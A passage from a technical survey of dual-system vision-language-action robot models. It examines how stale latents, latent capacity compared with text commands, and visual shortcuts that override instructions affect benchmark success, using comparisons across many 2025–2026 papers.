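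Papers classify π0.5 differently. Hancock and colleagues list it among the insulated models, but Driess and colleagues, from the company that built it, describe its original second training phase as joint.

Not all of the best recipes let gradients flow through the latent. The controlled comparisons from 2026 mostly favour it, and in Hancock and colleagues' closed-loop tests with both networks trained together from the start, it helped most when the VLM did not learn from action tokens. But models such as π0.6 pass hidden states to their action experts without sending any gradient back. These models most likely use hidden states instead of words because hidden states are faster and keep visual detail that a short sentence would leave out.

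## Acting on a latent that is out of date

Visual details in a latent, such as an object's position, soon go out of date when the robot or its surroundings move. The fast system always acts on a latent computed from an earlier image, because the slow system takes time to process each image and the fast system reuses the result until the next one arrives.

### How old the latent is

Suppose the slow system runs at 8 Hz and the fast system at 200 Hz, which is close to Helix's rates. A new latent arrives every 125 milliseconds and the fast system takes a step every 5 milliseconds, so it uses each latent for 25 steps. If computing a latent takes the full 125 milliseconds, the image it was computed from is 125 milliseconds old at the first step and almost 250 milliseconds old at the last. In general, the image's age ranges from *L* to *L* + *T*, where *L* is the computing time and *T* is the interval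 between latents.

A hand moving at 0.5 metres a second travels about 6 centimetres in 125 milliseconds and about 12 in 250. If the latent encodes the hand's position relative to a cup, that position can be wrong by more than the cup's width, even though the cup is still the correct target. Yang and colleagues also point out that VLAs often include the robot's position as text in the VLM's prompt, so the VLM's stored output no longer matches the sensor readings as soon as the robot moves.

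Wang and colleagues distinguish two delays. One is the time between the observation that the fast system uses and the action that results. The other is the age of the latent. In a single network, a larger VLM lengthens the time from observation to action. A dual-system model keeps that time short, but has to combine information from two moments:

action at time *t* = g(z from time *t* − Δ, observation at time *t*)

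Here Δ is the latent's age.

### Helix's offset in training

If every training example pairs a latent with an observation from the same moment, the fast system can learn to rely on positions in the latent that will be out of date on the robot. Helix avoids this by delaying the slow system's input during training. For each recorded moment *t*, the slow system receives the image from *t* − Δ, the fast system receives the observation from *t*, and the loss compares the output with the action recorded at *t*. This encourages the fast system to use the latent for whatever remains true after the delay and its own sensors for the rest.

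Figure matches the offset to the delay on the robot, but does not say whether the offset varies between training examples. A fixed offset would match the delay at only one of the 25 steps in the example above. Figure also does not report a comparison with a version trained without the offset. HiRT had already used randomly chosen delays in 2024, and several later models do the same.

### Fast-in-Slow's fixed ratio

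Helix's two systems run at their own pace on separate GPUs. The robots used in *Fast-in-Slow* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did not support this, so its two systems take turns at a fixed ratio. They also share weights, because the fast system is the last few of the 32 blocks in the VLM's language model. Two blocks were enough to get most of the benefit. A slow run processes an image and the instruction and saves hidden states from an intermediate block. In each fast run, the final blocks combine these with a new image, the robot's position and a 3D scan of the scene.

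In Fast-in-Slow, Chen and colleagues trained the fast system on latents from earlier moments and tested ratios of slow to fast runs from 1:1 to 1:8. A ratio of 1:4 worked best, even though 1:1 would give the most recent latents. At 1:4, the model averaged 69% success on ten tasks in the RLBench simulation and produced 21.9 actions a second. CogACT, another VLA with a 7-billion-parameter language model, reached 61% at 9.8 actions a second, and π0 reached 55% at 13.8. On two real two-armed robots, Fast-in-Slow averaged 68% and 74% success, while π0 averaged 59% and 61%. Fast-in-Slow's three-dimensional input may explain part of its lead.

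The paper also gives a control frequency of 117.7 Hz. That figure counts individual actions, which the model produces in chunks of eight, so it computes only about 15 new chunks a second.

*UniFS* objects that a fixed exchange rate cannot adapt to what the task demands. Zhang (2026), in *When to Ask for Help*, works out when adapting would pay. Let *c* be the cost of a slow run, *π* the chance per step that the fast system goes wrong and stays wrong until the next slow run, and *w* the weight given to failure. If *π* is constant, the best number of steps between slow runs is

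k = √(2c / wπ)

Because of the square root, the best interval between slow runs only doubles when each run takes four times as much compute. If *π* varies during a task, running the slow system when trouble is likely can work better than running it at a fixed interval, but the gain is small when each run takes little compute.

Frequent refreshes of the latent add little time in Fast-in-Slow. On one consumer graphics card, Zhang measured 52 milliseconds for a run of the slow system and 55 for an action from the fast one. By these figures, refreshing before every action takes 107 milliseconds per action, and refreshing once every four actions (the 1:4 ratio) takes an average of 68. Refreshing once every eight would save only another 6 or 7.

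### DuoCore-FS and parallel running

*Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (Zou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes DuoCore-FS, which runs its two systems in parallel, as Helix does. The robot maker Astribot supplies the model with its wheeled two-armed robots. The slow system, which has 3 billion parameters, updates a buffer one to three times a second. The buffer holds an embedding of the instruction and the hidden states of special query tokens. Training on the action error determines what these tokens extract. The fast system reads the buffer 25 to 30 times a second, along with new camera images.

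Training draws the delay at random from 0 to 25 camera frames. The upper limit is about two periods of the slow system, because a latent takes one period to compute and is then used for another. This is also why the latent in the 8-Hz example can be up to 250 milliseconds old.

The main test was a four-step task in which the robot fills a cup with popcorn. DuoCore-FS completed it in 18 of 20 attempts at 32.3 Hz, π0 in 17 of 20 at 12.5 Hz, and the slow system alone in 11 of 20 at 3.27 Hz. When the cup was in unfamiliar places, DuoCore-FS succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and π0 in 1 of 10. The speed advantage over π0 comes partly from software, because Zou and colleagues compiled their fast system for the graphics card but ran π0 in its original code. They did not test a version trained without random delays, and they leave moving scenes to future work.

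### Libra-VLA and predicted movements

A latent computed from a single image becomes more out of date with every step. *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong et al., 2026) therefore has the slow system predict a sequence of coarse movements, one for each coming step, with each component rounded to one of ten values. An engineer can read these movements but not a latent. The fast system uses its own camera images to refine the movements for the steps it is about to perform.

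One slow run covers *M* fast runs of five actions each. When *M* rose from 2 to 5, success on LIBERO fell from 97.2% to 95.3%, and the average computing time per fast run, including its share of the slow run, fell from 122 to 104 milliseconds. A single-network version took 220 milliseconds. The four times Wei and colleagues report, for *M* from 2 to 5, fit a slow run of about 60 milliseconds and a fast run of about 92, so doing the slow run less often can't save much more time.

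Almost all the loss occurred on the Goal suite, where success fell from 98.0% to 92.0%. Success on the other three suites changed by less than one percentage point. Wei and colleagues say the overall loss was small because the predicted movements are coarse, which leaves room for the fast system to correct them.

The predictions still come from an old image. If somebody moves the cup, the remaining predictions guide the robot towards its old position until the slow system runs again, and Libra-VLA has no way to detect and discard them. LIBERO does not test this because its scenes are static.

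### A cached context for driving

Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a simulated car in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*. They started from LMDrive, an agent with a 7-billion-parameter backbone. LMDrive runs its model on every other 50-millisecond tick of the simulator and repeats its last command in between.

In the new version, the backbone is frozen and caches its keys and values at every layer. Every four ticks it adds one camera frame to the cache without reprocessing earlier frames, so the cache is at most three ticks, or 150 milliseconds, behind. An action expert with 337 million parameters reads the cache and the current frame at every tick. The model needs about 32 milliseconds of computing per tick, whereas LMDrive needs 89 per run.

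| Agent | New commands per second | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 10 | 37.0% | 28.8 |
| New expert, every second tick | 10 | 82.1% | 34.0 |
| New expert, every tick | 20 | 94.0% | 32.9 |

The driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, did not rise with the faster rate. Collisions with other vehicles increased from 3.2 per kilometre with LMDrive to 11.2 with the full system. The simulator waits for each command. A complete step took 58 milliseconds, so in real time the car would receive about 17 commands a second.

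Li and colleagues trained the expert on caches of random age. In a test with fresh caches, the error in its predicted path was 3.1 centimetres, compared with 3.7 for an expert trained only on fresh caches. This shows that random ages improve training in general, but the test did not measure how much they help when the cache is stale.

### DASH and larger VLMs

Wang and colleagues designed DASH so that a larger VLM would not slow down the robot. The fast system takes 50 milliseconds per run whatever the size of the VLM, because it never waits for a new latent. Training draws the latent's age at random, up to the longest delay measured on the running system. The model does not get the latent's age as an input, so it has to learn from the data how much to rely on old information.

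To test this, Wang and colleagues changed the RoboTwin simulation so that the world keeps moving while the model computes. They compared DASH with a synchronous version, in which each new chunk waits for both networks, and with a version that runs like DASH but was trained only on fresh latents.

| VLM parameters | Synchronous rate | Synchronous success | Parallel, fresh latents in training | DASH, 20 Hz |
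|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 9.7 Hz | 64.5% | 61.8% | 65.5% |
| 2 billion | 7.6 Hz | 66.4% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| 4 billion | 5.5 Hz | 63.6% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 4.1 Hz | 62.7% | 62.7% | 65.9% |

Each success rate comes from 250 attempts, too few to tell whether the differences within a row are real. Averaged over the four sizes, the success rate was 64.3% without parallel running, 63.1% with parallel running alone, and 67.5% with both parallel running and training on old latents.

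On the real humanoid, DASH succeeded in 23 of 24 attempts and the synchronous version in 16. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the way DASH aligns overlapping action chunks, so the gap is little evidence about the latent. They also describe their tasks as quasi-static, meaning that little moves apart from the robot.

### OpenHelix's 60-step test

Cui and colleagues found a case in which a stale latent made almost no difference, although all these designs are based on the assumption that it is a problem. They trained OpenHelix on latents and observations from the same moment, then varied the number of fast steps per latent from 1 to 60 in testing. An attempt lasts at most 60 steps, so at the upper end the VLM ran only once, on the first image.

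Cui and colleagues report similar performance at every update interval they tested, even when the target object moved during the attempt. Across all 1,000 CALVIN chains, their final model completed an average of 3.45 tasks per chain with a new latent every 10 steps and 3.44 with one latent for the whole attempt. On reworded instructions, the averages were 2.26 and 2.20, and both differences could be due to chance.

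One explanation is that the fast system's own cameras make up for the stale latent. OpenHelix's controller, 3D Diffuser Actor, can follow moving objects without any VLM. It may need the latent only to identify the task and then be able to find the block itself, which would mean the design works as intended.

Alternatively, the latent may have held nothing that changes during an attempt. Cui and colleagues lean towards this explanation because the latent, when decoded, mainly summarised the instruction. If they are right, running the VLM again wastes computation, and a model that encodes the instruction once could do the same job. The controller alone already works this way and scores 3.27 on the standard instructions.

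OpenHelix's final version makes the strict form of the second explanation less plausible. Cui and colleagues also trained its latent to predict the coming movement, which depends on where the arm and the objects are. If the latent learned to do this, it must change during an attempt. Yet refreshing it still made no difference, so the controller either got the same information from its cameras or did not use that part of the latent.

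### A test that would separate the explanations

An experiment could independently vary whether the latent is fresh or old and whether the fast system has a live camera image. If the live image compensates for an old latent, an old latent should do much more harm when there is no live image. If the latent contains nothing that changes, its age should not matter in either case. For a fair comparison, the versions without a live image would need to be trained separately, since a controller that has always had one may fail without it for reasons unrelated to the latent's age.

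A second kind of task would test whether the slow system ever needs to run again. Suppose the instruction is to pick up the block nearest the drawer, and somebody swaps two blocks while the arm is moving. The fast system receives images of both blocks but not the words of the instruction, so it needs a new latent to determine which block is now correct.

DASH covers only half of the first experiment, because it tests the fast system with and without its image encoder on old latents but not on fresh ones. With the 4-billion-parameter VLM, removing the encoder lowered success from 69.5% to 55.0%, so the fast system depends on its own view. But the encoder is also the only part of DASH's vision trained on robot data. Fine-tuning the VLM without the encoder gave 62.6% success, which suggests that some of the 14.5-point loss came from losing features adapted to robot data, not from losing recent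 ones.

DASH's gain from training on old latents hints that its hidden states contain information that goes out of date, since old and fresh latents would otherwise be interchangeable. But the driving study found a benefit from random ages even with a fresh cache, so the gain could have another cause.

The driving study also never varies the age of the cache alone in its driving tests. Its expert completed more of the route at 20 Hz than at 10 Hz, but that comparison changes how often the expert acts on a new camera frame.

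Zhang fine-tuned Fast-in-Slow on RLBench, compared latents up to eight fast steps old, and found no benefit from fresher ones. The latent changed by a distance that grew with the square root of its age, but the actions hardly changed. We can't tell from this experiment why the fast system is insensitive to the change, because it didn't include a version of the model without the live camera. Zhang also warns that success rates can measure the value of refreshing the latent only if the model is already competent at the task.

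In tests with moving objects, however, delays lowered success. *RAVEL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the VLM's output while the action expert keeps running, and gives the expert the age of that output as an extra input. On a benchmark of moving objects, success fell from 46.89% to 31.11% as the observation delay rose from two steps to eight. In a separate test, longer intervals between VLM updates lowered success to 38.22%. Adding a small encoder for current images raised success only from 44.06% to 46.94%, so the VLM's updates were still needed.

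RAVEL's action expert draws on the VLM's features or its stored keys and values, which can include the locations of objects, while OpenHelix passes a single vector that mostly encodes the instruction. OpenHelix's 60-step result is therefore good evidence about that vector but weak evidence about models that pass on the whole image. *D²-VLA* (2026) tries to address stale latents in such models by using a small adapter to update the stored keys and values with new visual information between VLM runs.

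## How much a latent can carry and how much it does carry

OpenHelix's latent has 512 numbers, yet it seems to convey little more than the instruction. The length of a vector is a poor guide to its effect on the robot, so it helps to separate three quantities:

- Capacity is the number of bits the vector could hold.
- Information is the number of bits it does hold about the scene and the task.
- Use is the part of that information that changes the robot's actions.

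One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so two bits can identify one of four cups. A latent might have room for thousands of bits and hold the positions of all four cups, while the fast system responds only to the two bits that identify the correct cup.

### The ceiling

A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values. For a vector of 512 such numbers, the capacity is

512 × 16 = 8,192 bits.

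At eight updates a second, which is close to Helix's rate, this comes to about 65,000 bits a second. A written command has a much lower ceiling. If each token comes from a vocabulary of 32,000, a ten-token command can hold

10 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 150 bits,

or about 1,200 bits a second at the same rate. The latent has about 55 times as much room.

Real messages carry far less information than both maximums allow. After "pick up the", only a few words are plausible, so the next word adds much less than 15 bits. A fast system also can't respond differently to every possible vector. If it could distinguish only 16 levels of each number, the latent's capacity would fall to 2,048 bits.

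The benchmarks require far less information than either upper limit. A ten-token message can hold both the choice of one of CALVIN's 34 tasks, which takes five or six bits, and an object's position to the nearest millimetre within a cubic metre, which takes about 30.

Generation time limits text more than capacity does. A VLM writes a sentence one token at a time, but it can produce a latent in a single forward pass. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Reasoning as a Distribution* that generating one short plan vector takes about 80 times less computation than writing out one chain of reasoning.

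### What the slow system can add

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits what a latent can hold:

I(z; y) ≤ I(x; y)

Here *x* is the slow system's input, *z* is the latent and *y* is any fact about the scene or the correct action. *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality holds because the slow system computes *z* using only *x* and its fixed weights. If a box hides the cup from the camera, *z* can't reveal which side of the box the cup is on. The slow system may use its weights to guess, for example, that the cup is near the kettle, but it would make the same guess in every kitchen that produced the same image.

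The latent can still be more useful to the fast system than the original input. For example, Helix's S2 applies knowledge in its weights that a small controller lacks when it turns "desert item" into a signal that singles out the toy cactus, even though it adds no information about the table in this formal sense.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *The Layer Mystery of VLA* that the form of the information matters. They trained an action network on hidden states from each layer of three frozen VLMs in turn, with three training runs per layer. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so a later layer can't hold more information about the action than an earlier one. If only the amount of information mattered, the first layer would be the best choice.

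The layer that gave the highest success ranged from the 3rd to the 31st, depending on the VLM and the benchmark. In one VLM, the 31st of 36 layers gave the highest success on LIBERO, 98.4%, although the 30 layers before it held at least as much information. Those earlier layers must hold it in a form that is harder for the action network to extract. The last layer was never the best. On CALVIN, another VLM gave 64.4% success with its 11th layer and 39.6% with its last. *FocusVLA* (2026) similarly concludes, from a different model, that the way a VLA uses visual information limits its success more than the quality of that information does.

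### The bandwidth argument

The argument that latents are better because they carry more, of which Shentu and colleagues' dance example is one version, needs four premises:

1. A latent has room for more information than a short sentence.
2. The slow system has information that matters for the action, that a short sentence would leave out, and that the fast system can't get elsewhere.
3. Training puts this information into the latent.
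4. The fast system uses it.

The capacity calculation supports only the claim about how much a latent can carry. Whether the slow system has more to send than a short sentence could hold depends on the fast system's own sensors. GR00T N1's fast system has no camera, so a short sentence would leave out much of what it needs. A few words could often tell Helix's S1, which receives camera images directly, what the person wants.

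Cercola and colleagues tested how much a plan matters when the fast system can work out the decision without it. They concluded that a plan can affect behaviour only if it contains information about the decision that the observation doesn't already supply, which they call the redundancy principle. *LangForce* (2026) derives a related limit for instructions. Once the image is known, an instruction can add no more information about the action than the uncertainty that remains about the instruction itself.

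In one of Cercola and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot had to move one of two bowls. The written instruction didn't name the bowl, so only the plan could specify it. The first set of demonstrations followed the robot's existing habits, which made the choice partly predictable from the scene. The second set showed both choices in the same scene. Changing only the demonstrations raised the plan's effect, measured as the difference in outcomes between opposite commands, from 0.19 to 0.65. The plan had enough capacity in both cases, but the fast system learned to rely on it only when it could no longer predict the choice from the image.

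In another experiment, the target object became invisible partway through the task. A plan computed before the object disappeared raised success by up to 36 percentage points over the original π0 and worked much better than a new plan computed from each later image. An old latent can therefore be better than a new one if the older image showed something the newer one doesn't.

A richer message can also make the fast system's job harder. *GAE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a controller small enough to run quickly has little capacity left for interpreting a VLM's abstract features. Its VLM instead sends a few three-dimensional waypoints and a final gripper pose, which the controller refines using an uncoloured scan of the scene. *GAE* reuses the same controller on new tasks without retraining it.

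Liu, Huang and colleagues report that this system outperformed other general-purpose models on all 11 simulated two-armed tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, because their controller also learned from 150,000 recorded movements paired with 3D scans. Sending the waypoints straight to the robot's joints worked much worse, so the controller still had to supply detail missing from the message.

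### OpenHelix with and without the image

Cui and colleagues tested whether training puts visual information into OpenHelix's latent. In one version, they removed the image from LLaVA's input, so the latent came from the instruction alone. In another, they kept the image and added an auxiliary task of predicting the arm's upcoming movements from the latent.

The CALVIN scores were:

| Version | Original instructions, first 100 chains | Original instructions, all 1,000 | Reworded instructions, all 1,000 |
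|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | not reported | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| Latent from text only | 1.77 | not reported | not reported |
| Latent from image and text | 3.45 | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| Latent from image and text, with auxiliary task | 4.01 | 3.45 | 2.26 |

With 1,000 chains, the standard error of a difference between two versions is about 0.08, so chance could easily explain the ordinary latent's gain of 0.03 on the original instructions. The gain of 0.30 on reworded instructions is about four standard errors, so the VLM evidently helped with unfamiliar wording. As with LCB, though, text might have helped as much.

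On the original instructions, the auxiliary task's gain was 0.56 on the first 100 chains but only 0.15 on the full test of 1,000. On reworded instructions, the gain across all 1,000 chains was 0.54, which is too large to attribute to chance. *VLA-Adapter* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) later listed OpenHelix at 4.08 on the original instructions, so a later version of OpenHelix probably did better.

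Removing the image reduced performance by 1.68 tasks per chain, which suggests that the latent depends heavily on LLaVA's visual input. Yet Cui and colleagues also conclude that the VLM merely passes on the meaning of the instruction, partly because the latent's similarity to different words barely changed when a block moved.

By itself, the controller reads the instruction through a text encoder and scores 3.27. OpenHelix replaces that encoder with the latent, and when LLaVA computes the latent from text alone, the score is only 1.77. Lack of visual information can't be the whole reason, because the text encoder has none either. Removing the image must also have made the latent a worse representation of the instruction, possibly because LLaVA's visual training left it less suited to producing this kind of latent without an image.

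The latent could also contain visual information that stays the same throughout an attempt, such as the layout of the desk. Removing the image would then lower the score, but updating the latent during the attempt would not affect it. Comparing the latent with individual words might miss a position that the network encodes in some other way.

A better test would replace the image in LLaVA's input with one from a different scene. LLaVA would still receive the kind of input it was trained on, but the visual information would be wrong. If the score stayed near 3.45, the latent's visual content would hardly matter. If it dropped sharply, the controller must be using that content.

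### Comparisons of latents with text

Cercola and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They trained one version of π0 to accept several kinds of message, including a plan latent, a decision from a separate reasoning model that works in written language, and an ordinary written instruction. They placed two cubes in front of a simulated robot.

| Message | Effect of opposite commands | Attempts in which the robot grasped a cube |
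|---|---|---|
| Plan latent | 0.54 | 33% |
| Decision from the language reasoner | 0.02 | 50% |
| Written instruction | 0.18 | 13% |

With the language reasoner, the robot grasped cubes more often, but the cube it was supposed to pick barely affected its choice. The plan latent had a much larger effect. When Cercola and colleagues sent conflicting messages, the robot followed the latent in all 240 attempts. The effect of the written instruction is harder to judge because the robot grasped cubes too rarely to show much about its choice.

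This result favours the latent, but it doesn't support the bandwidth argument. The plan consisted of three numbers that the researchers designed to represent the choice. At 16 bits each, they can carry 48 bits, less than a third of what the ten-token command can. A two-number plan that a network learned from recorded movements steered the robot about equally well. The plan's advantage therefore came from its form, which the action network could easily learn to use. The whole study took place in simulation, and in the LIBERO experiment the plan interface itself lowered the grasp rate by 27 percentage points.

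*CoT-WAM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) passes eight latent tokens from a 4-billion-parameter VLM to a world action model. Replacing the VLM with a frozen text encoder lowered success from 99.0% to 98.0% on LIBERO and from 78.6% to 68.65% on LIBERO-Plus. The larger drop shows that the VLM helps when the scene or wording changes. But the comparison doesn't show that the VLM has to send a latent, because the text-encoder version had no VLM.

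They also tested long household tasks in which a planner sent written subtasks to a world action model called Fast-WAM:

| System | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM without a planner | 0.63% | 2.50% |
| Fast-WAM with written subtasks from a VLM | 0.83% | 0.21% |
| Fast-WAM with subtasks chosen using the simulator's own data | 5.63% | 2.71% |
| CoT-WAM with a latent | 20.42% | 25.42% |

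CoT-WAM's lead is large, but the systems also differ in how well they carry out a given step. The planner in the third row had access to the true state of the simulation, so it could choose subtasks far more reliably than a VLM. Fast-WAM still failed at least 94% of the time with this planner, probably mostly because it couldn't carry out the subtasks. CoT-WAM was also better at short, single-skill tasks (29.63% against 16.48% for Fast-WAM without a planner), and it was trained differently from the Fast-WAM versions that received subtasks.

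*SimpleMemVLA* allows a comparison of words and latents within a single message. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed it for tasks in which the robot must remember something it saw up to a minute earlier. The VLM processes the recorded video and writes one sentence about the current subtask. For each token in the sentence, the action network receives both the embedding and the hidden state, and only the hidden state can reflect details of the video that the words leave out.

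Yin and colleagues report that the hidden states carry most of the control that depends on the past, while the embeddings mainly keep the movement stable. The action network must therefore be using some of the details in the hidden states. But this model learned with both hidden states and embeddings available. A model that could send only words might learn to write more detailed sentences if its training examples contained them.

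*Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) reports a similar advantage for latents in reasoning within a single model. Written reasoning improved success only marginally, while training the model to reason in latents improved it much more. That experiment is more about how a model reaches its decision than about how one network instructs another. In LCB's comparison, which involved two networks, a model well trained to write commands nearly matched the latent on short reasoning tasks.

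None of these comparisons changes only whether the fast system receives a sentence or a latent. A controlled comparison would keep the VLM, fast system, recordings and amount of training the same. It would also report results with and without the extra time the VLM takes to write a sentence, because a latent could perform better just by reaching the fast system sooner.

### More tokens or better training

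Adding latent tokens increases capacity, but in VLA-Adapter it improved performance only up to a point. Wang, Ding and colleagues varied the number of tokens from 1 to 512 and chose 64. Fewer tokens gathered too little information from the images and text, while more added redundancy that hurt performance.

Another test on LIBERO's Long suite compared 64 trained tokens with the VLM's ordinary hidden states. The success rate was 90.2% with the tokens and 85.8% with the hidden states when they came from the last layer, and 92.6% and 90.6% when they came from every layer. Using both together gave 95.0%. A short latent designed for the controller can thus work better than a longer one in which the controller has to find the relevant information.

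The smaller gaps in these results are uncertain. Liu, Yang and colleagues note that earlier studies of this interface trained each version only once, and that differences of one or two points can be smaller than the variation between training runs. In their own repeated tests, combining several layers did worse than the best single layer in 47 of 54 cases. *ABot-M0* (2026) also conflicts with VLA-Adapter on trained tokens. The ordinary hidden states of its VLM, which had already learned from robot data, worked better without added tokens.

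Too few tokens can clearly reduce success on harder tasks. *PriorVLA* (2026) normally uses 144 query tokens. Halving that number lowered success from 90.5% to 88.0% on the easy versions of four simulated tasks and from 61.5% to 51.5% on the hard versions. *LaST0.5* (2026) reached 99.6% on LIBERO's Spatial suite with three latent tokens and did slightly worse with six or twelve. That score left almost no room for improvement, so the test couldn't have detected a benefit from extra capacity.

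The size of each latent shows a similar pattern. In *RotVLA* (2026), which represents movements as rotations in an abstract space, 16 dimensions worked better than 8 or 32. With 8, the space couldn't express enough variety, and with 32 it was harder to train.

What the tokens learn to represent may matter more than their number. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026) added empty tokens to a VLA without changing its training objective, and the success rate either barely changed or fell, in one case by an average of 1.2 percentage points. When the same number of tokens were trained to predict a compact description of the coming movement, the success rate rose substantially, especially on long tasks.

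CoT-WAM shows the same effect with a fixed capacity of eight tokens. In the first stage of training, the tokens are used to predict both the task's wording and an image of the scene a short time later. Removing the image prediction lowered success on LIBERO-Plus from 78.6% to 73.85%, and removing the text prediction instead lowered it to 76.7%.

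## Whether the fast system follows the instruction

A latent can contain the whole instruction without affecting which task the robot carries out. This can happen when the training recordings let the fast system work out the task from the image alone. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) calls this a visual shortcut, in which scene features that correlate with a task replace the instruction.

### Why training permits the shortcut

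Let *v* be the image, *ℓ* the instruction and *a* the action. *LangForce* uses Bayes' rule to split the robot's choice of action into two factors:

p(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) · [ p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v) ]

The first factor describes which movements are usual in this scene. The second raises the probability of movements that fit the instruction. If the image already reveals the instruction, seeing the movement as well doesn't make the instruction any easier to guess. The second factor is then close to 1, which leaves

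p(a | v, ℓ) ≈ p(a | v).

Training does little to prevent the fast system from ignoring the instruction. Xu and colleagues prove that if the image leaves at most *ε* of uncertainty about the instruction, the best model without the instruction has a loss at most *ε* higher than the best model with it. Suppose 99 of 100 recordings in a kitchen show one task and the other recording shows a different one. The uncertainty is then about 0.08 bits, so ignoring the instruction barely raises the average loss, even though the robot will fail whenever someone asks for the rarer task.

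To measure how well a robot can perform from the picture alone, *LangForce* trained a model similar to GR00T without any instructions. It succeeded in 99.6% of attempts on LIBERO's Object suite (98.8% for the same model with instructions), 90.2% on Spatial (97.8%) and 86.0% on Long (92.0%). On the Goal suite, where all ten tasks start from the same scene, it succeeded in only 9.8% of attempts (97.4% with instructions), close to the 10% a robot would score by always performing the same one of the ten tasks.

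Even on the 24 simulated GR-1 tabletop tasks, where most scenes contain extra objects, the model without instructions scored 44.7%, close to the normal model's 47.8%.

### Removing or translating the words

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested normally trained models by changing only the prompt. The models included OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions, and X-VLA, a smaller model with about a billion parameters.

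| Model | Object suite, correct instruction | Object suite, empty prompt | Goal suite, correct instruction | Goal suite, empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

Without an instruction, all four models can complete some Object tasks but almost no Goal tasks. When the prompt named the wrong object, GR00T N1.5 still completed the original task in 50% of Object attempts, compared with 70% when it had no instruction. The wrong name may have drawn the robot away from the original task in some attempts. But GR00T's percentages are consistent with only 30 attempts per condition, so chance could explain the gap.

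An empty prompt is unlike anything in normal training, so a drop in success doesn't prove that a model was using the meaning of the missing instruction. With an empty prompt, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 89.2% to zero on the Object suite, where the picture is enough to identify the task. The model seems to need a familiar sentence to work properly, even if that sentence adds no necessary information.

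π0.5 shows a different weakness. When Grant and colleagues told it "do not" followed by a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% for the normal instruction. The difference is only three attempts. Robot recordings rarely come with instructions about what not to do, so π0.5 probably recognised the name of the task and had never learned what "not" changes.

Translating the instructions produces much the same pattern as leaving the prompt empty. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate fell from 97.1% in English to between 50.8% and 65.3%, and π0.5's fell from 96.9% to between 55.4% and 61.2%. With French instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at Object tasks, but in only 15.2% of attempts at Goal tasks.

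The wording of the instruction matters most at certain steps. In a sample of 100 failures, 53 began when the robot moved towards the wrong target and 18 when it tried to grasp the object. Dong and colleagues shifted π0.5's hidden states towards those recorded with English instructions, but only at steps where language had a strong influence. The success rate rose to about 80% in every language, so the model still had the skills it needed. Shifting them at every step worked almost as well, which weakens the case for selecting the steps.

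### New tasks in familiar scenes

A harder test is to ask the robot for a different task that the scene also allows. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, wrote 50 such tasks for LIBERO's scenes. Some use objects that were only in the background during training, and others use new objects. The researchers recorded whether the robot completed the new task or the one it had practised in that scene.

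| Model | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Lack of skill could explain some of the low scores on new tasks, but not how often the robots completed old ones instead. In one set of scenes, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robot had learned to handle, and average success with the same new instructions doubled from 20% to 40%. The robots had therefore been failing some new tasks that they could do, because they went to the familiar object instead.

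Fang and colleagues address this with guidance like RoboDual's, which compares predictions made with and without the instruction. It raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained model made the prediction without the instruction. Each prediction also took at least 1.6 times as long, which is a drawback for a system meant to be fast.

Leaving out the instruction in some of π0.5's training examples, much as RoboDual leaves out its latents, lowered success on one suite of new tasks from 24.4% to 3.7%. Examples without instructions give a model even more practice at acting on the image alone. RoboDual may not have the same problem, since it drops the latents only while training the specialist.

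### Following the words to the wrong place

Some failures to follow an instruction come from associating an object's name with a location, rather than from visual shortcuts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, asked six models for a different object in a familiar scene. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third model mostly went to the place they had learned for that scene. π0, its variant π0-FAST, and π0.5 responded to the new words, but usually went to where the named object had stood in training.

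π0.5 had not lost the ability to find the object. When Zhang and colleagues moved it, the attention from the words naming it followed it to its new position, while the arm usually returned to the old one.

The instruction reaches π0.5's action expert by two routes. The image tokens attend to the instruction, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens. The action tokens can also attend to the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn and counted how often the gripper first closed on the moved object:

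- With both routes open, it did so in 29 of 200 attempts.
- With the route through the image blocked, it never did.
- With the direct route blocked, it did so in 64.

The route through the image guides the arm to the object, while the direct route pulls it back to the remembered place. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, because both routes lead to the same spot. Strengthening the image route and removing the direct one raised the success rate on the Object suite with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, without retraining.

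The controller in a model like Helix has no instruction tokens to attend to. But the single latent vector it receives could also come to represent a remembered place instead of an object, and success rates in familiar scenes would not reveal this.

### Where the words take effect

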